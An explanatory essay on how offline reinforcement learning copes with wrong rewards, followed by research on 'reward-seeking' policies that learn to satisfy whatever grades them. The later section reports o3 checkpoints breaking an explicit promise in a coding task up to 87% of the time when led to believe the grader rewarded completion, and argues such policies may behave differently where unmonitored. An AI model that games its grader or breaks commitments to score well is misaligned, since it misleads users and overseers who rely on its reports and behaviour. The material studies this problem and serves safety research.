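In a forum discussion of AI risk, one participant argued that such failures come from online learning rather than from RL as such, and that offline RL is surprisingly robust when the reward is wrong. The evidence came from *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which Li, Misra and colleagues trained five offline methods on datasets after replacing every reward with zero, a random number or its own negative. The tasks included making a simulated one-legged robot hop forward without falling. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than behavioural cloning, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward.

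The cause is a combination of pessimism and how people collect data. The hopping robot's recordings stopped when it fell, so falling takes a policy outside the data. A pessimistic policy stays within the data, so it keeps hopping whatever the reward. Li and colleagues call this tendency a *survival instinct*. Cloning lacks it because it copies each recorded action without accounting for where the action eventually leads.

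The robustness disappears when a policy can stay within the data and still perform badly. In another task, where a two-legged robot had to run, every recording lasted 1,000 steps however well the robot ran. With wrong rewards, most policies did no better than the recorded behaviour or a clone of it. The methods were also more sensitive to the reward when the data came from a mixture of policies, because such data contained many different ways to survive.

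Some of these experiments tested transfer to new environments, though the shift was mild. In 15 tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object or opening a drawer, the researchers trained on 110 recordings per task and tested on 50 goals absent from the data, keeping the task and the arm the same. The two methods with the strongest guarantees of pessimism generally matched or beat cloning, even when trained on wrong rewards. But cloning often beat offline RL trained on the true reward, and in those tasks, robustness to a wrong reward was no reason to prefer offline RL. The baselines were cloning and offline RL with the true reward, so the experiments don't measure how much worse online RL would have done.

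Another participant in the forum discussion objected that a method which avoids unfamiliar situations will not learn to do anything new. The hopping robot is a partial counterexample, because it learned to keep going even though many of the recorded attempts ended in a fall. But it learned this in the environment that produced the data, and the same pessimism may have limited offline RL on new Procgen levels.

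More varied data may also involve a trade-off between transfer and robustness to a wrong reward. Recordings from more levels helped every offline method on Procgen, but recordings of more varied behaviour made offline RL depend more on a correct reward. Because these are different kinds of variety, a dataset with many levels and consistently good play might provide both benefits. None of this extends to DPO, which has no comparable pessimism. Reversing all the labels in its dataset would make its loss favour the worse answers.

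### Policies that follow the grader

A policy can also learn to satisfy whatever grades it, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. This resembles the goal misgeneralisation of the CoinRun agents, which learned to go right. A reward-seeking policy behaves identically to one that pursues the intended goal as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

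To separate the two, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader by fine-tuning two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

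The models were checkpoints from an online RL run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, without safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests about style, the tendency to follow the grader also rose during training, though its strength varied between tests.

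This matters for transfer because a new environment may have a flawed grader or none. A reward-seeking policy could score well on every held-out test with a reliable grader and still behave differently where its work is not graded. Højmark and colleagues compare earlier with later stages of online RL, and models trained to cheat with unmodified ones, but they do not compare online with offline training. A useful test would apply their method to models that learned the same tasks by imitation, including one that imitated the late o3 checkpoint.

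Such a tendency might spread even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this theoretically, using a simple policy trained with GRPO in which a trait had no effect on the reward but tended to occur in better actions. The trait became more common during training, and it became rarer when it tended to occur in worse actions. It couldn't spread if no action showed it at the start.

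*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that training in more varied environments makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in any environment, while a habit suited to one environment earns reward only there. In the model, with enough variety, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it starts out very rare.

The model compares more and less varied RL, so it doesn't show that offline training would avoid the problem, and imitating highly rewarded answers could copy the same trait. Training on more environments raised test scores on Procgen, but the prediction complicates the advice to do so if it holds for real language models. Varied training could teach a policy to look for the grader as well as teaching it general skills, and an ordinary test score would not distinguish grader-seeking from general skill.
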